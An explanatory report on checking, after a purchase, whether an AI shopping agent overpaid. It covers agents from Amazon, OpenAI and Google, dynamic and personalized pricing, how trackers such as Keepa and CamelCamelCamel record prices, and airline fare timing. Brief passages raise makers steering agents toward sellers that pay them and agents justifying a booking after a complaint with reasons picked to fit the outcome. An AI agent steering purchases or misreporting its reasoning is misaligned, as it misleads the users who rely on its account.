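# Checking the price of an AI agent's purchase afterwards, when prices change and differ between buyers

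## What does it mean to check an agent's purchase price afterwards?

A purchasing agent is AI software that chooses and buys something for a user, with or without a final confirmation. The user asks for, say, a pair of wireless headphones for under $150, and the software searches shops, picks an offer and pays with the user's stored card. A price check, made after the purchase, compares the price paid with another price. For example, the user looks up what the same headphones cost at another shop, or what they cost last month, to see whether the agent paid more.

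The price an agent paid is one of the easiest things to check about it, because the price is on the receipt and anyone can look up another one to compare. But the second price usually comes from another day, another buyer or a slightly different purchase, so a gap between the two can have several causes unrelated to how well the agent searched. Those causes have to be told apart before anyone can judge the agent.

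### What purchasing agents can buy

By late November 2026, Amazon, OpenAI and Google all ran agents that could pay for products as well as recommend them. The agents differ a good deal in where they can shop and how much they do on their own.

Amazon's shopping agent is Alexa for Shopping, which replaced an earlier assistant, Rufus. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, and they need neither a Prime membership nor an Echo speaker to use its successor. The functions Amazon listed in late October include filling a cart from past orders, restocking pet food or detergent on a schedule, and buying an item outright once its price falls to an amount the customer set. Scheduled restocking only adds items to the cart, which the customer must still review and pay for. The agent also offers a "Buy For Me" button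 for eligible products from other retailers, which has Amazon complete the order on the retailer's site with the customer's payment and delivery details.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November. It lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay by Visa, Mastercard or American Express, at first only for US subscribers to the Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check on every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The agents can buy only from websites that allow them. Amazon does not, and United Airlines has announced that it will block agents from booking tickets.

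Google offers two ways to buy through its services. The first is Universal Cart, which reached American users in October and collects products from different shops in one place. Infobae's *Google lanzó un carrito de compras con IA que reúne productos* (2026) names Nike, Sephora, Target, Walmart and Wayfair among the first retailers to take payment through it, and reports that the retailer always remains the seller. The second is the task mode of Google's assistant, Gemini, which became free in six countries on 17 November. Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026) reports that it can sign into websites with stored passwords and pay with a stand-in card number, and that Google admits it makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. The shopper can set a spending limit and confirm before Gemini buys, according to PYMNTS's *Google Brings Its Wallet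 to the iPhone* (2026).

For now, the agent usually shops and a person approves the purchase. Walmart announced in October that agents would get their own profiles on a customer's account. The customer approves each purchase by default but can let an agent buy without approval up to a limit, for which Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200, according to the Polish report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). Most people seem to want the approval step. In a survey by the identity-management company Okta, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), 31% of consumers were likely to let an agent complete a purchase they had not reviewed.

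The total value of purchases made by AI agents is still small. Digiday reports that the research firm eMarketer expects agents to handle $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. By comparison, the National Retail Federation expects more than $1 trillion in sales from this holiday season alone.

### Why a user would want to check

An agent's maker can earn money from the sellers whose goods the agent buys. OpenAI did this with Instant Checkout, its first attempt at shopping. It charged merchants 4% of the transaction's value, or $5.16 on a $129 order, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said at the launch in September 2025 that the fee was small and did not affect merchants' prices or ChatGPT's product results. Quartz (2026) reported that few merchants joined, partly because of the fee. The product ended in March 2026. OpenAI takes no cut with ChatGPT Wallet "for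 now", according to Constantin's summary of CNBC's reporting.

Amazon's position is different again because it runs the shop where its agent does much of its buying. Mint's *How AI is disrupting shopping* puts advertising at roughly a tenth of Amazon's revenue, so companies already pay the agent's maker to promote their products.

None of this shows that any of these agents has overpaid. Payments from sellers give the maker a motive for steering, which means moving a buyer towards an option that serves someone else's interest, whether or not its price is higher. The user can't easily tell whether the maker acts on that motive, because they never saw the search. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) describes agents as a way to bypass search engines, product reviews, online listings and shopping carts. Shoppers would otherwise see rival prices in those places, often without looking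 for them. An approval screen showing the items, the total and the card lets the user catch a wrong colour or an alarming sum, but it doesn't help them work out whether another shop had the same thing for $20 less.

An agent may also simply shop badly, and at present that is perhaps the better reason to check. This autumn Visa had 22 personal agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair dryer, with 15 attempts each. Only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or an appropriate suggestion, according to Infobae's *Los asistentes de IA que pagan por el usuario* (2026), which takes the figure from Fortune. Visa is building payment services for such agents, so it had little reason to make them look bad.

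In this report, a price check happens after an agent has made a purchase, and it does not have to rely on the agent's own opinion of the deal. Shoppers already ask AI assistants for that opinion before they buy. Google's *What this year’s Black Friday trends say about how people shop* reports that prompts to Gemini like "is this a good deal?" rose 190% in a year. Gemini can now place the order as well.

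### Prices that move and prices that differ

Two pricing practices do most of the damage to a simple comparison, and people often mix up their names.

Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time for all buyers alike, based on demand, stock or rivals' prices. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026), a glossary by two American consumer and privacy groups, gives the example of a car park that reprices the same space every four hours.

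Personalized pricing means quoting buyers different prices for the same thing based on data about them. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term that also appears in several laws. In one case from the same glossary, hotel prices differed by $500 between someone searching from the San Francisco area and someone searching from Phoenix.

Some writers use these terms more loosely. Geoghegan and colleagues accept that dynamic pricing can use personal data, and they note that Maryland's new ban on surveillance pricing is labelled "dynamic pricing". When checking a price, it helps to keep dynamic and personalized pricing strictly separate, because they make the comparison unreliable in different ways. A price recorded last Tuesday under dynamic pricing was available to everyone then but may be gone now, whereas under personalized pricing even a price recorded at the moment of purchase may never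 have been available to this user.

Sources disagree about how often the second problem arises. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction*, Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at the research firm GlobalData, doubts that personalized pricing is very widespread among mainstream retailers, although he sees it becoming more common. Geoghegan and colleagues consider it common already, and cite a Federal Trade Commission inquiry in which seven vendors of such pricing tools disclosed 250 client companies. Those disclosures are evidence that companies buy the tools, but much weaker evidence about what any one shopper paid for headphones. Saunders and the glossary agree that the matter is hard to settle because shoppers see only their own prices.

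The benchmark price is the price the checker compares with the price paid, such as last month's low on a price chart. The counterfactual price is the price the seller would have quoted at the same moment to another buyer, or to the same buyer without the agent. If an agent bought the headphones at 9:14 p.m., the price the user's sister would have seen on her phone then is a counterfactual price.

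Benchmark prices are easy to find. For example, Amazon's assistant can display up to a year of an item's price history on request. The counterfactual price is usually more useful, but there is no record of it unless someone else happened to request a quote at the time of the purchase. Much of the skill in checking a price lies in using benchmarks to estimate the counterfactual price.

### Taking the gap apart

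The way to get there is to split the gap between the two prices into its possible causes:

price paid − benchmark price = difference in time + difference in buyer + difference in terms + difference in product + recording error + remainder

A difference in time arises when the seller charged another price on another day. A difference in buyer arises when the price depended on who was asking, whether through personalized pricing or a discount for members or students. A difference in terms covers costs that come with the item, such as shipping and fees. A difference in product means that the benchmark is for a slightly different item, such as another model or a used copy. Recording error means that the benchmark was wrong, perhaps because the service that recorded it missed a coupon.

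After these corrections, the benchmark becomes the lowest price at which this user could have bought this product, on these terms, at that moment. If the agent paid more than that, only the excess, or remainder, can be attributed to its search.

In an invented example, an agent buys headphones for $129 including delivery, and a price chart shows a low of $99. To find out how much of the $30 difference the agent wasted, if any, the user checks where the $99 came from and corrects for the differences between the two prices one at a time.

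| What differed about the $99 offer | Kind of difference | Amount | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another seller offered the item in an opened box; the agent bought it new | Product | $4 | $103 |
| The chart left out shipping | Terms | $6 | $109 |
| Only members of the shop's paid programme got the price, and the user is not one | Buyer | $8 | $117 |
| The price belonged to a sale that ended weeks before the purchase | Time | $12 | $129 |
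| The chart recorded the price correctly | Recording error | $0 | $129 |

The corrected benchmark equals the price paid, so on this evidence the agent did not miss a cheaper offer that the user could have taken that day.

Small changes in the facts would alter the verdict. If the sale had still been running when the agent bought, the correction for time would be zero, the corrected benchmark would be $117, and the remaining $12 would count against the search. If the user had belonged to the members' programme and the agent had checked out without signing in, the $8 would no longer be a difference between buyers, because this user could have had the discount. It would be part of the remainder instead.

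A checker can easily put too much weight on the remainder in the last line of this calculation. The remainder is the part of the price difference that the checker has not explained, so it includes the effect of any correction the checker forgot. A user who overlooks the members' price in the example will find an $8 overpayment that did not happen. An error can also hide a saving. If shipping on the $99 offer would have cost $9, the agent paid $3 less than the corrected benchmark, but a checker who entered $6 would miss this.

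When discounts are percentages, the split between the causes is also less exact than a table makes it look, because it depends on which discount you count first. Suppose an item costs $100, a sale takes 20% off and members get another 10% off the reduced price, so a member pays $72 during the sale. Counting the sale first attributes $20 of the $28 gap to the sale and $8 to the membership. Counting the membership first attributes $10 to the membership and $18 to the sale. Neither order is the right one, but the total is $28 either way, so the remainder, which is the figure that matters for judging the agent, stays the same.

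A real difference in price doesn't have to come from the agent's carelessness or bias. Amazon blocks OpenAI's agents, so a user who compares one of their purchases with Amazon's price is using an offer the agent couldn't take. The user could have taken it, so the extra $10 or $20 is a real cost of using the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent searched badly among the shops open to it.

A remainder of zero does not show that the agent bought well. The calculation takes the product and the moment of purchase as given, but the agent may have chosen both. In Visa's test, many agents never asked for basic facts, such as whether the buyer wanted the television for video games. An agent that buys an unsuitable television at the lowest price in the country, for example, has a remainder of zero.

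Whether the agent bought at the right time is harder to judge. Suppose the user who wanted the $129 headphones had given the agent three weeks to buy them, and it bought them on the first day, four days before they went on sale for $117. Timing explains the whole $12 difference, and the remainder is again zero. The agent was unlucky if the shop cut its price without warning. But if the shop holds that sale in the same week every November, the agent could have found the pattern in past prices and waited, as an attentive human shopper would have.

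## How do price-history trackers record prices, and what can they show?

A price-history tracker repeatedly records a product's price and charts it. The two main outside trackers for Amazon are CamelCamelCamel, which began in 2008, and Keepa, which belongs to a German company. Amazon now also offers its own price history. These charts are the easiest source of a benchmark price because the user only has to look up the product and the date.

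A price-history tracker draws the continuous line on its chart from separate checks, and each check records only some of the prices Amazon shows for the product. A user who doesn't know when the tracker checked, or which price it recorded, can easily blame an agent for overpaying when it didn't.

### How CamelCamelCamel gets a price

CamelCamelCamel requests its prices from Amazon through an API, an interface that lets software request product data. Amazon provides the API to members of its affiliate programme, which pays websites a commission for sending it buyers. Daniel Green, one of the tracker's founders, explained the method in a podcast interview, Software Engineering Daily's *SED 837 Transcript* (2019). The tracker's software builds separate lists of products for each country, putting the products that users are watching first. It works through the lists around the clock, requesting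 and saving the current data for each product, and builds a new list when one is finished. A new product joins the database when it appears in a search on the site, or when someone activates the tracker's browser extension on the product's page.

Amazon limits how many requests a partner can make, based on the sales the partner brings in. In 2019 CamelCamelCamel covered more than 100 million products and could update 20 of them with one request, so a single pass through all of them would have taken five million requests. At a hypothetical ten requests a second, that is almost six days, so the order in which the service checks products matters a great deal. Kantra (2021), in *How to use CamelCamelCamel*, reported that the service checked 6 million products daily, some of them several times an hour.

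A tracker may therefore have many recorded prices for a popular television and almost none for an obscure cable. Green said that searches on the site use up more of the requests during the holiday season, which slows updates for products nobody is watching. This is also when shops run their biggest sales. Setting a price alert on CamelCamelCamel before giving the agent its task moves the product up the list, so the user will probably have a better record to check the purchase against.

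Amazon changed this route in 2026. CamelCamelCamel still used the old interface, the Product Advertising API, in November 2025, according to Mashable's *What is camelcamelcamel?* (2025). Amazon's *Welcome to Product Advertising API 5.0* gives 15 May 2026 as its retirement date, and software that still calls it now gets an error message, according to Amazon's *PA-API 5 Deprecation Notice*. The replacement, the Creators API, is open to publishers, influencers and affiliate partners. Amazon's *Migrating to Creators API from Product Advertising API* promises the same functions, but developers need new credentials and must handle a new format for sellers' offers. A tracker that switched late or misread the new format could have a gap or a false jump in its charts from around that date. An odd price from May 2026 is therefore worth confirming with another source, though the change isn't evidence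 that any tracker made an error.

### How Keepa gets a price

Keepa's methods are harder to determine. In 2021 it was using its customers' browsers to collect data. *Data exfiltration in Keepa price tracker*, a security analysis published that year, examined the messages between Keepa's server and its browser extension, which had at least two million users. When a user opened an Amazon product page, the extension sent Keepa the product's identification number and its ratings. The server also instructed the extension to load particular Amazon pages in the background and extract details such as the price, the availability and the seller's name. One of those pages was for an air compressor that the analyst had never looked at.

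Keepa may have stopped doing this; the analyst later said that the behaviour could have changed since publication. In the August 2026 listing for its Firefox extension, Keepa says that the extension sends the product's number (to draw the chart), a token that identifies the user's Keepa account and, optionally, the browser type and extension version. It adds that "No page content is sent to us." In its Chrome listing, however, Keepa says that the extension has permission to make its own requests to Amazon pages, for purposes that include revealing prices that Amazon hides from the product page. This permission doesn't show that Keepa uses it for bulk collection, but these statements don't explain how the company gets most of the prices for the 7 billion products it claims to cover.

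Keepa sells its data to other software, and requests from that software trigger some of its checks. According to Seller Assistant's *Get Keepa product*, the manual for one such program, if the stored record is more than an hour old, Keepa by default fetches a new one before it answers. A product that many professional sellers look up should therefore have a denser history than one that nobody looks up. Keepa updates the details of individual sellers' offers separately, at irregular intervals and less often than its other data.

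### Which price is on the chart?

Several sellers can offer the same product on one Amazon page. Amazon attaches one of these offers, called the featured offer or Buy Box, to its main purchase button. An agent that presses the button buys the featured offer, which may come from Amazon or another seller and isn't necessarily the cheapest.

Keepa keeps separate series for these prices. keepaapi's *keepa.Api Methods*, the manual for a programming tool that retrieves Keepa's data, lists the series by name. Series whose names end in "SHIPPING" include delivery in the price.

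| Keepa series | What it records | Shipping included, going by the name? |
|---|---|---|
| AMAZON | Amazon's own price when it is the seller | No |
| NEW | Lowest marketplace price for a new item | No |
| NEW_FBM_SHIPPING | Lowest price for a new item that the seller ships itself | Yes |
| BUY_BOX_SHIPPING | The featured offer | Yes |
| LISTPRICE | The list price, which may not be on offer anywhere | No |
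| LIGHTNING_DEAL | Short deals that run for a limited time | No |
| Coupon fields | A discount in money or per cent, either one-time or for subscriptions | Not a price |

Comparing a purchase with the wrong price series can suggest an overpayment that didn't happen. Suppose an agent buys a kettle for $64 with free delivery (the numbers are invented). The NEW series stands at $56 at that moment, but the seller offering that price charges $9 for delivery, for a total of $65. A user who checked against NEW would think the agent had overpaid by $8, when it had paid $1 less than that seller's total. The right series for this purchase is BUY_BOX_SHIPPING, which stands at $64. A user who picked LISTPRICE, at $90, would instead think the agent had saved $26.

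An overpayment may not show up even in the right price series. If the kettle's page had a $5 coupon that the agent failed to apply, the featured offer price would match the receipt, and the user would have to check the coupon fields to find the $5 overpayment.

CamelCamelCamel's charts have fewer lines because the service records only the lowest offer in each of three categories: Amazon's own price, other sellers' new items and other sellers' used items. CamelCamelCamel's *Why don't your prices include shipping and handling?* explains that these prices exclude shipping because Amazon doesn't share it. Another seller's delivered price can therefore be higher than the charted one. Kantra adds that the service sometimes has to guess whether the price featured on a page is Amazon's own. Mashable found that it also misses coupons, and cites a 2011 blog post by Green saying that it can't monitor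 Lightning Deals. An agent that bought through such a deal would appear to have paid less than the lowest available price.

A tracker may also have no featured offer to record. According to Seller Assistant, an offer may lose its eligibility for the main purchase button if its price with shipping is higher than what other retailers charge. Sellers further down the page may still offer the product, so a gap in the featured-offer price history doesn't mean that nobody could buy it.

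### Why averages need weighting by time

Many people compare a price with the average over the last month or quarter, since a single low price may have been a fluke. But a tracker typically adds an entry only when the price changes, so a plain average of the entries gives a price that lasted an afternoon the same weight as one that lasted three weeks.

Here is an invented record covering 30 days.

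| Price | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| $100 | 20 days |
| $80 | 1 day |
| $60 | 1 day |
| $100 | 8 days |

The plain average of the four entries is $85. To weight by time, multiply each price by the number of days it lasted, add up the results and divide by the total number of days:

(20 × $100 + 1 × $80 + 1 × $60 + 8 × $100) ÷ 30 = $98

An agent that bought the product on day 25 for $100 would appear to have overpaid by $15 against the plain average and by $2 against the weighted one. The weighted average describes the month much better, since the price was $100 on 28 of the 30 days. Keepa's statistics use weighted averages, but someone who downloads the raw entries and averages them in a spreadsheet will get the plain average of $85.

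Even the $2 shouldn't count against the agent, because the shop never offered the product at $98. An average can show whether a price was unusual for the product, but the user needs the price on day 25, which was $100, to judge the agent's search.

Missing data can distort an average too. If the product was out of stock for ten of the 30 days, the total should be divided by 20, because the other ten days had no price. A new product may not have enough history to fill the period. According to Seller Assistant, Keepa then averages whatever data it has, so a 90-day average for a product it started tracking twelve days ago covers only those twelve days.

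### What happens between two checks

Suppose a tracker checks a product at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. A price drop that lasts two hours gets onto the chart only if one of these checks falls within it, so it has to begin in the two hours before a check. If the drop is equally likely to begin at any time, the probability of this is 2/6, or one in three. With one check a day it is 2/24, about 8%. With a check every hour the tracker can't miss it. The general rule is

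probability of recording the drop = length of the drop ÷ time between checks

as long as the drop is shorter than the time between checks. If there were twelve two-hour drops in a year, the tracker with four checks a day would record four of them on average, and there is a two-in-three chance that it missed the deepest one. So the "lowest price ever" on a chart is only the lowest price that the tracker happened to record.

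The rule assumes that the timing of the drops is unrelated to the timing of the checks, which could easily be false. A tracker that checks once a day at 3 a.m. will never record a sale that the shop holds every evening.

Prices on Amazon can change fast enough for this to matter. Kantra wrote in 2021 that they changed as often as every 15 minutes. At that rate, a check every six hours would record one price in 24. Much of the movement comes from repricers, programs that monitor competitors' prices and adjust a seller's own "in real-time", in the words of Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ*. Green told Software Engineering Daily about two such programs raising each other's prices until a textbook cost $1 million, because somebody had forgotten to set an upper limit. He had also noticed Amazon's own prices falling in small steps and jumping back up after a purchase. He took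 this to be experimentation, but that was an outsider's impression from seven years ago.

A gap between checks can mislead in either direction. If the tracker misses a short drop, an agent that failed to use it looks better than it should. If the tracker misses a short rise and the agent bought during it, the chart shows a lower price than anyone could have paid at that moment.

The times on the chart can also be late, since the tracker detects a change only at its next check. Suppose the shop cuts a price from $100 to $80 at 1 p.m., the agent buys at 2 p.m., and the tracker records the cut at 6 p.m. The chart still shows $100 at 2 p.m., so the agent seems to have paid $20 less than the shop was charging. If the price had instead risen from $80 to $100, the agent would seem to have paid $20 too much.

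A flat line is ambiguous for the same reason. If a tracker records only price changes, a week without an entry may mean that it checked fifty times and the price never moved, or that it didn't check at all. Keepa stores the time of its last update separately from the time of the last price change, which shows how recently it updated the record but not whether it checked the price during an earlier flat week.

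### How the charts compare with receipts

A simple way to test a price tracker is to look up purchases whose price is already known. In SlashGear's *Camelcamelcamel May Be Popular, But How Does It Compare*, a reporter looked up past orders from Amazon's British site on Keepa, CamelCamelCamel and Honey, PayPal's coupon-finding extension. Printer ink had cost £19.99 in September 2025. Keepa showed that price, while CamelCamelCamel showed £16.76 and Honey showed £16.97. Keepa also showed the correct price, £16.99, for a pair of night-driving glasses bought in January. CamelCamelCamel had no history for the glasses and began tracking them when the reporter looked them up. Honey showed $5.99 and then, after a refresh, a current price of £9.99.

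If an agent had bought that ink, a user checking CamelCamelCamel would have concluded that it overpaid by £3.23, while a user checking Keepa would have found no overpayment. SlashGear didn't establish why the figures differed. CamelCamelCamel may have had an outdated price or the price of another offer, and in either case the gap isn't evidence of how well the buyer searched.

The reporter tried other products too and called Keepa the clear winner, but published figures for only two purchases, a very small sample. The Australian consumer group CHOICE got a better result for CamelCamelCamel in a two-week test, apparently from early 2025. *Product price trackers compared* reports that CamelCamelCamel and Honey were both up to date on a robot vacuum cleaner, a printer and a smartphone. Many people watch products like these, so the tracker's queue may well explain part of the difference. CHOICE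 checked prices each weekday and compared them with the trackers' charts. The test was too short to reveal errors in older records, and weekday checks could easily miss changes that lasted a few hours. CHOICE also found that some trackers covering other shops still showed the old price several days after a change.

It seems reasonable to prefer Keepa for checking a past purchase, and to check a second tracker before blaming the agent. If the two trackers disagree, at least one has missed a price change or followed a different offer.

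### Amazon's own price history and auto-buy

Amazon puts a price history link next to the price on eligible product pages, and customers can ask its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, whether an item has been cheaper recently. As of 16 November 2026, Amazon offers price histories covering 30, 90 and 365 days in the United States, the UK, Canada, India, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. It reports that more than 100 million customers have used the feature this year.

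Amazon runs the site that displays its prices, so it could log every change as it happens, including the two-hour drops that an outside tracker misses. The choice of what to display still matters. On Amazon's seller forum, Seller_kWzASERYhgus6 complained in *Alexa Price History TOTALLY misleading and false* that the chart showed a product's price moving up and down and mentioned shipping costs added by the seller, although neither price nor shipping had changed in 30 days. Another seller replied that the product did carry $6.83 in shipping. Amazon's representative asked for a support case but didn't settle the matter. The chart may have switched between prices with and without delivery, but one unverified complaint can't establish that.

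Whether a price looks like a discount also depends on how far back the chart goes. If a product costs $80 for most of the year, rises to $100 in October and drops to $90 for Black Friday, the 30-day view shows a $10 price cut, but the 365-day view shows that $90 is $10 more than usual.

The same assistant's auto-buy function orders an item once its price falls to the customer's limit. If it works as described, the purchase price is never above the limit, so comparing them can't reveal a bad purchase. Suppose a customer sees a low of $80 on the chart and sets the limit at $85. The price falls to $84, the assistant buys, and the next day the price is $72. The assistant did what the customer asked, but it might have been wiser to wait. Whether the customer saved anything depends on which earlier price counts as normal.

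A price check on an auto-buy order should therefore compare the price paid with other offers available at that moment, rather than with the limit. Another seller on the same page might have had the item for $79. The user should also compare the limit with the receipt's total, since a limit of $85 on the item alone would allow a total of $91 if delivery cost $6.

### What an outside tracker adds

For a purchase like this, Amazon runs the agent that places the order, keeps the record that the customer would use to judge the result, and may also be the seller. This is a problem even if every recorded price is accurate, because Amazon decides which offer the chart follows, how delivery counts, how far back the chart goes and which products have one. Each of these choices can make a purchase look better or worse, and the customer can't see the data behind them.

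An outside tracker such as Keepa keeps its own record of Amazon's prices, which a user can compare with Amazon's price history. If Amazon's chart showed a kettle at $80 throughout October but Keepa had recorded $64 for two weeks of that month, the user would know to check which offer each had followed. The outside record would also still be available if Amazon shortened its own history or removed the feature.

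CamelCamelCamel is only partly independent of Amazon. Its prices come from Amazon's interface, so it would copy any wrong price the interface supplied. Its income also comes largely from Amazon, which pays it a small percentage of every sale it refers. Green told Software Engineering Daily that the tracker reluctantly added display advertising when commissions were down. He had heard that people inside Amazon were split roughly evenly over whether the tracker added sales or merely delayed them, and he said Amazon could shut down the business if it wanted to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the tracker agreed to Amazon's request to stop recording prices in some regions, according to Wikipedia's *Camelcamelcamel*.

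The tracker earns a commission when a visitor buys, which gives it a reason to make today's price look good. But people use the site because it sometimes shows them that they should wait, and they would soon stop using it if it made every price look good. Keepa depends less on commissions, since it sells subscriptions and access to its data.

Amazon's price history, Keepa and CamelCamelCamel also record only prices on Amazon. Mashable's shopping reporters use CamelCamelCamel to judge discounts at Walmart and Best Buy, which works well enough for spotting a poor deal. This method is less useful for judging purchases by an agent that can't shop on Amazon, such as OpenAI's.

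### What a chart can prove

A price-history chart is good evidence of the public price, the one Amazon was showing to shoppers in general, if it uses the right series and the tracker checked the price close to the time of purchase. That is enough to settle a fair number of disputes. For example, an agent might report that it paid $64 for a kettle because the kettle was never cheaper that day. If Keepa recorded a featured offer of $55 an hour before the order and again an hour after, the agent's claim needs an explanation.

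A price-history chart can't prove what Amazon quoted to a particular buyer. CamelCamelCamel gets its prices through an interface for affiliates, without signing in as the shopper. Keepa's extension loaded pages in the background in 2021, and the security analysis found that it was designed to do so in a session separate from the user's own, which would give it the price for an unknown visitor. A discount or surcharge for one customer would normally leave no trace in either record.

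If the receipt for the kettle shows $69 and the chart shows $64 at the same minute, the extra $5 could be a delivery charge, another seller's offer, a short price rise between two of the tracker's checks, or a price that Amazon showed only to this buyer. The receipt and the seller's name can usually confirm or rule out the first two, and a tracker with more frequent checks might show the third. The last could be tested only if someone else had requested a quote for the same kettle at the same time.

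## Can anyone tell afterwards whether a flight or hotel was booked at the right time?

An airline can't add seats to a flight that sells well, and it earns nothing from a seat that is still empty at departure. Hotels have the same problem with rooms. So both adjust their prices as the date approaches, depending on how many seats or rooms are left and how many late buyers they expect. The travel industry calls this form of dynamic pricing "revenue management".

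An agent that books a trip has to decide when to buy as well as what to buy. If a user finds the same flight $60 cheaper a week later, that often doesn't mean the agent bought too early. To judge the timing, it helps to know first how the airline set the two fares.

### Why a fare can jump when one seat sells

Airlines divide the work between three departments. One decides which aircraft flies the route, which determines the number of seats. A second sets the possible fares and their conditions. The third, revenue management, decides how many seats to sell at each fare.

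*The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing* (Williams, 2021 working paper; published in *Econometrica* in 2022) gives an example of a fare list from Alaska Airlines. It has a saver economy fare at $174.60, further economy fares at $189.60 and $217.60, and an unrestricted one at $334. The airline sells the first three only until 14 days before departure. Thirteen days before departure, the cheapest of these tickets therefore costs $334, even if nobody has bought a seat since the day before.

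Between such deadlines, the fare depends mostly on what the airline could earn by holding a seat for a later buyer. Ken Littlewood, an employee of the British airline BOAC, worked out a rule for this in 1972. If there are two fares, the airline should sell a seat at the low fare only when

low fare ≥ high fare × probability that a later buyer would take the seat at the high fare

Here is an invented flight with fares of $200 now and $400 for late buyers.

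| Seats left | Chance that enough late buyers come to fill them all | Average revenue from holding one of them back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $160 | Sell one at $200 |
| 3 | 60% | $240 | Hold all three |
| 2 | 80% | $320 | Hold both |
| 1 | 95% | $380 | Hold it |

With four seats left, the airline offers the $200 fare. After someone buys one, each of the three remaining seats is worth more than $200 to hold, so the next person to search sees $400. If the airline then lowers its forecast after a quiet week, and the chance of filling all three seats drops to 45%, holding the third seat is worth only $180, so the $200 fare comes back.

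Checking the price immediately after the agent books can mislead the user. If the agent took the last $200 seat, the user sees a price of $400 and may think the agent saved $200 through good timing, when the agent's own purchase raised the price.

Airline pricing software is cruder than its reputation. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) uses the code and internal data of a large, unnamed US airline. The airline's program recalculates prices every day, but it treats all future demand as a single block and ignores competitors' fares. Staff think the program tends to set fares too low, so they inflate its demand forecasts by 15% on average. A high fare may therefore reflect an inflated forecast rather than a nearly full plane.

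The jumps are large because the list has few fares. According to Disabled World's summary of the same research, when the airline would have liked to raise a fare by $100, about half the price of an average one-way ticket, it did so only about 20% of the time, because it had no fare at that level. Some airlines are now experimenting with continuous pricing, under which a flight with 100 seats could have 100 different prices. Natan expects this to make fares much more variable. If so, a fare looked up even an hour after the booking will be a weaker benchmark than it is now.

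### How fares move as departure approaches

Williams recorded daily fares for 12,119 US flights over the last 60 days before departure, in 2012 and 2019, mostly on routes that only one airline flew nonstop. Over those 60 days, the average fare rose from about $200 to nearly $400, and a typical flight's fare changed about ten times. Fares tended to rise after a booking and to hold steady or fall when nobody booked. Well before departure, increases and decreases were about equally common. Close to departure, fares rose whether or not seats were selling, which Williams attributes to late buyers, many of them business travellers, who are willing to pay more.

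Hortaçsu and colleagues studied one airline's data on nearly 300,000 flights over two years, covering 470 domestic routes. Fares rose by more than 70% on average in the last 120 days before departure, and more than doubled on over a quarter of the routes. Over 62% of buyers would have paid less a week earlier, and only 8% would have gained by waiting. The airline didn't personalize its fares, so these figures reflect changes over time rather than differences between buyers. Its practice doesn't show whether the more recent claims about individual fares at Delta and JetBlue are true.

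The 62% figure shows how easily a price chart can make an agent look as if it booked at the wrong time. If a user asks on Monday for a flight to be booked, and a chart shows that the fare was $50 lower the previous Wednesday, the agent could not have bought it at that price. The $50 would count against the agent only if it already had the task on Wednesday and delayed booking.

The 8% figure suggests an agent should normally buy such tickets straight away, but this may not hold everywhere. Williams's sample included a few routes with competing airlines, where systematic increases were smaller and decreases more common. *Fare Game* (2025), a mathematical study of ticket pricing, charts average fares on four sample routes in 2022, and on three of them the fare dropped shortly before departure. Neither of the larger studies covers international flights, so an agent that waits to buy a ticket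 from New York to Rome isn't necessarily making a mistake.

### The hindsight problem

Suppose a flight costs $300 today. The agent estimates from past fares that there is a 60% chance it will cost $380 next week and a 40% chance it will cost $240. The average cost of waiting is

0.6 × $380 + 0.4 × $240 = $324

Buying now is $24 cheaper on average than waiting, so the agent buys. In 40% of such cases the fare then falls, and a user who checks a week later seems to have overpaid by $60. The agent had the same information on the day of the booking whether the fare later rose or fell, so the fall doesn't make the decision a mistake.

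The same check would make waiting look like the right decision in the 40% of cases where the agent then paid $240, even though waiting costs the user an extra $24 per trip on average.

Alerts set only for price drops are especially misleading. Across 100 bookings like this one, they would show the user about 40 overpayments totalling $2,400. They wouldn't show the other 60 bookings, where buying early saved $80 each time, or $4,800 in total. The user would think the agent had wasted $2,400 when it had saved $2,400 overall.

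Comparing the purchase with the lowest fare at any time before departure is an even harsher test. If four later fares each had an independent 40% chance of being below $300, the chance that at least one was lower would be 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Real fares are not independent from week to week, so the true figure would differ. But the more later fares a user looks at, the more likely one is to be lower than the agent's, however well the agent chose.

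A fair test uses only what the agent could have known when it booked. In the example, waiting costs less on average than buying at $300 only if the chance of a price fall is above about 57%. The test is therefore whether the agent had good reason to think a fall was that likely, such as a sale the airline holds every year. The chance of the flight selling out is a reason to buy sooner, and about 16% of the flights in Williams's data did sell out.

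To make this test possible, the agent would have to save its forecast when it books, along with the fares it saw. An explanation written after a complaint is much weaker evidence, because by then the agent can look up what happened to the fare and choose reasons to fit.

Even with a saved forecast, a single booking can't show whether the forecast was good, because an estimated 40% chance of a fall is compatible with either outcome. A reviewer needs many bookings with similar forecasts to see whether fares fell in about 40% of them. If they fell in 65%, the average cost of waiting was really $289, and the agent's rule of buying at once was bad.

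How many bookings would this take? Each decision to buy in the example gains $80 or loses $60 compared with waiting, so the results scatter widely around the average gain of $24. Their standard deviation, a measure of that scatter, is about $69. For the average gain to stand out from chance by a common statistical standard, the number of bookings has to be around

(2 × $69 ÷ $24)² ≈ 33

A family that flies twice a year would need more than 16 years to collect this many bookings. An employer with many travelling staff, or the agent's maker, could do it in a month. But bookings from the same month are less informative than the formula assumes, because one rise in fuel prices could push up all the fares together.

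### Can software predict fares?

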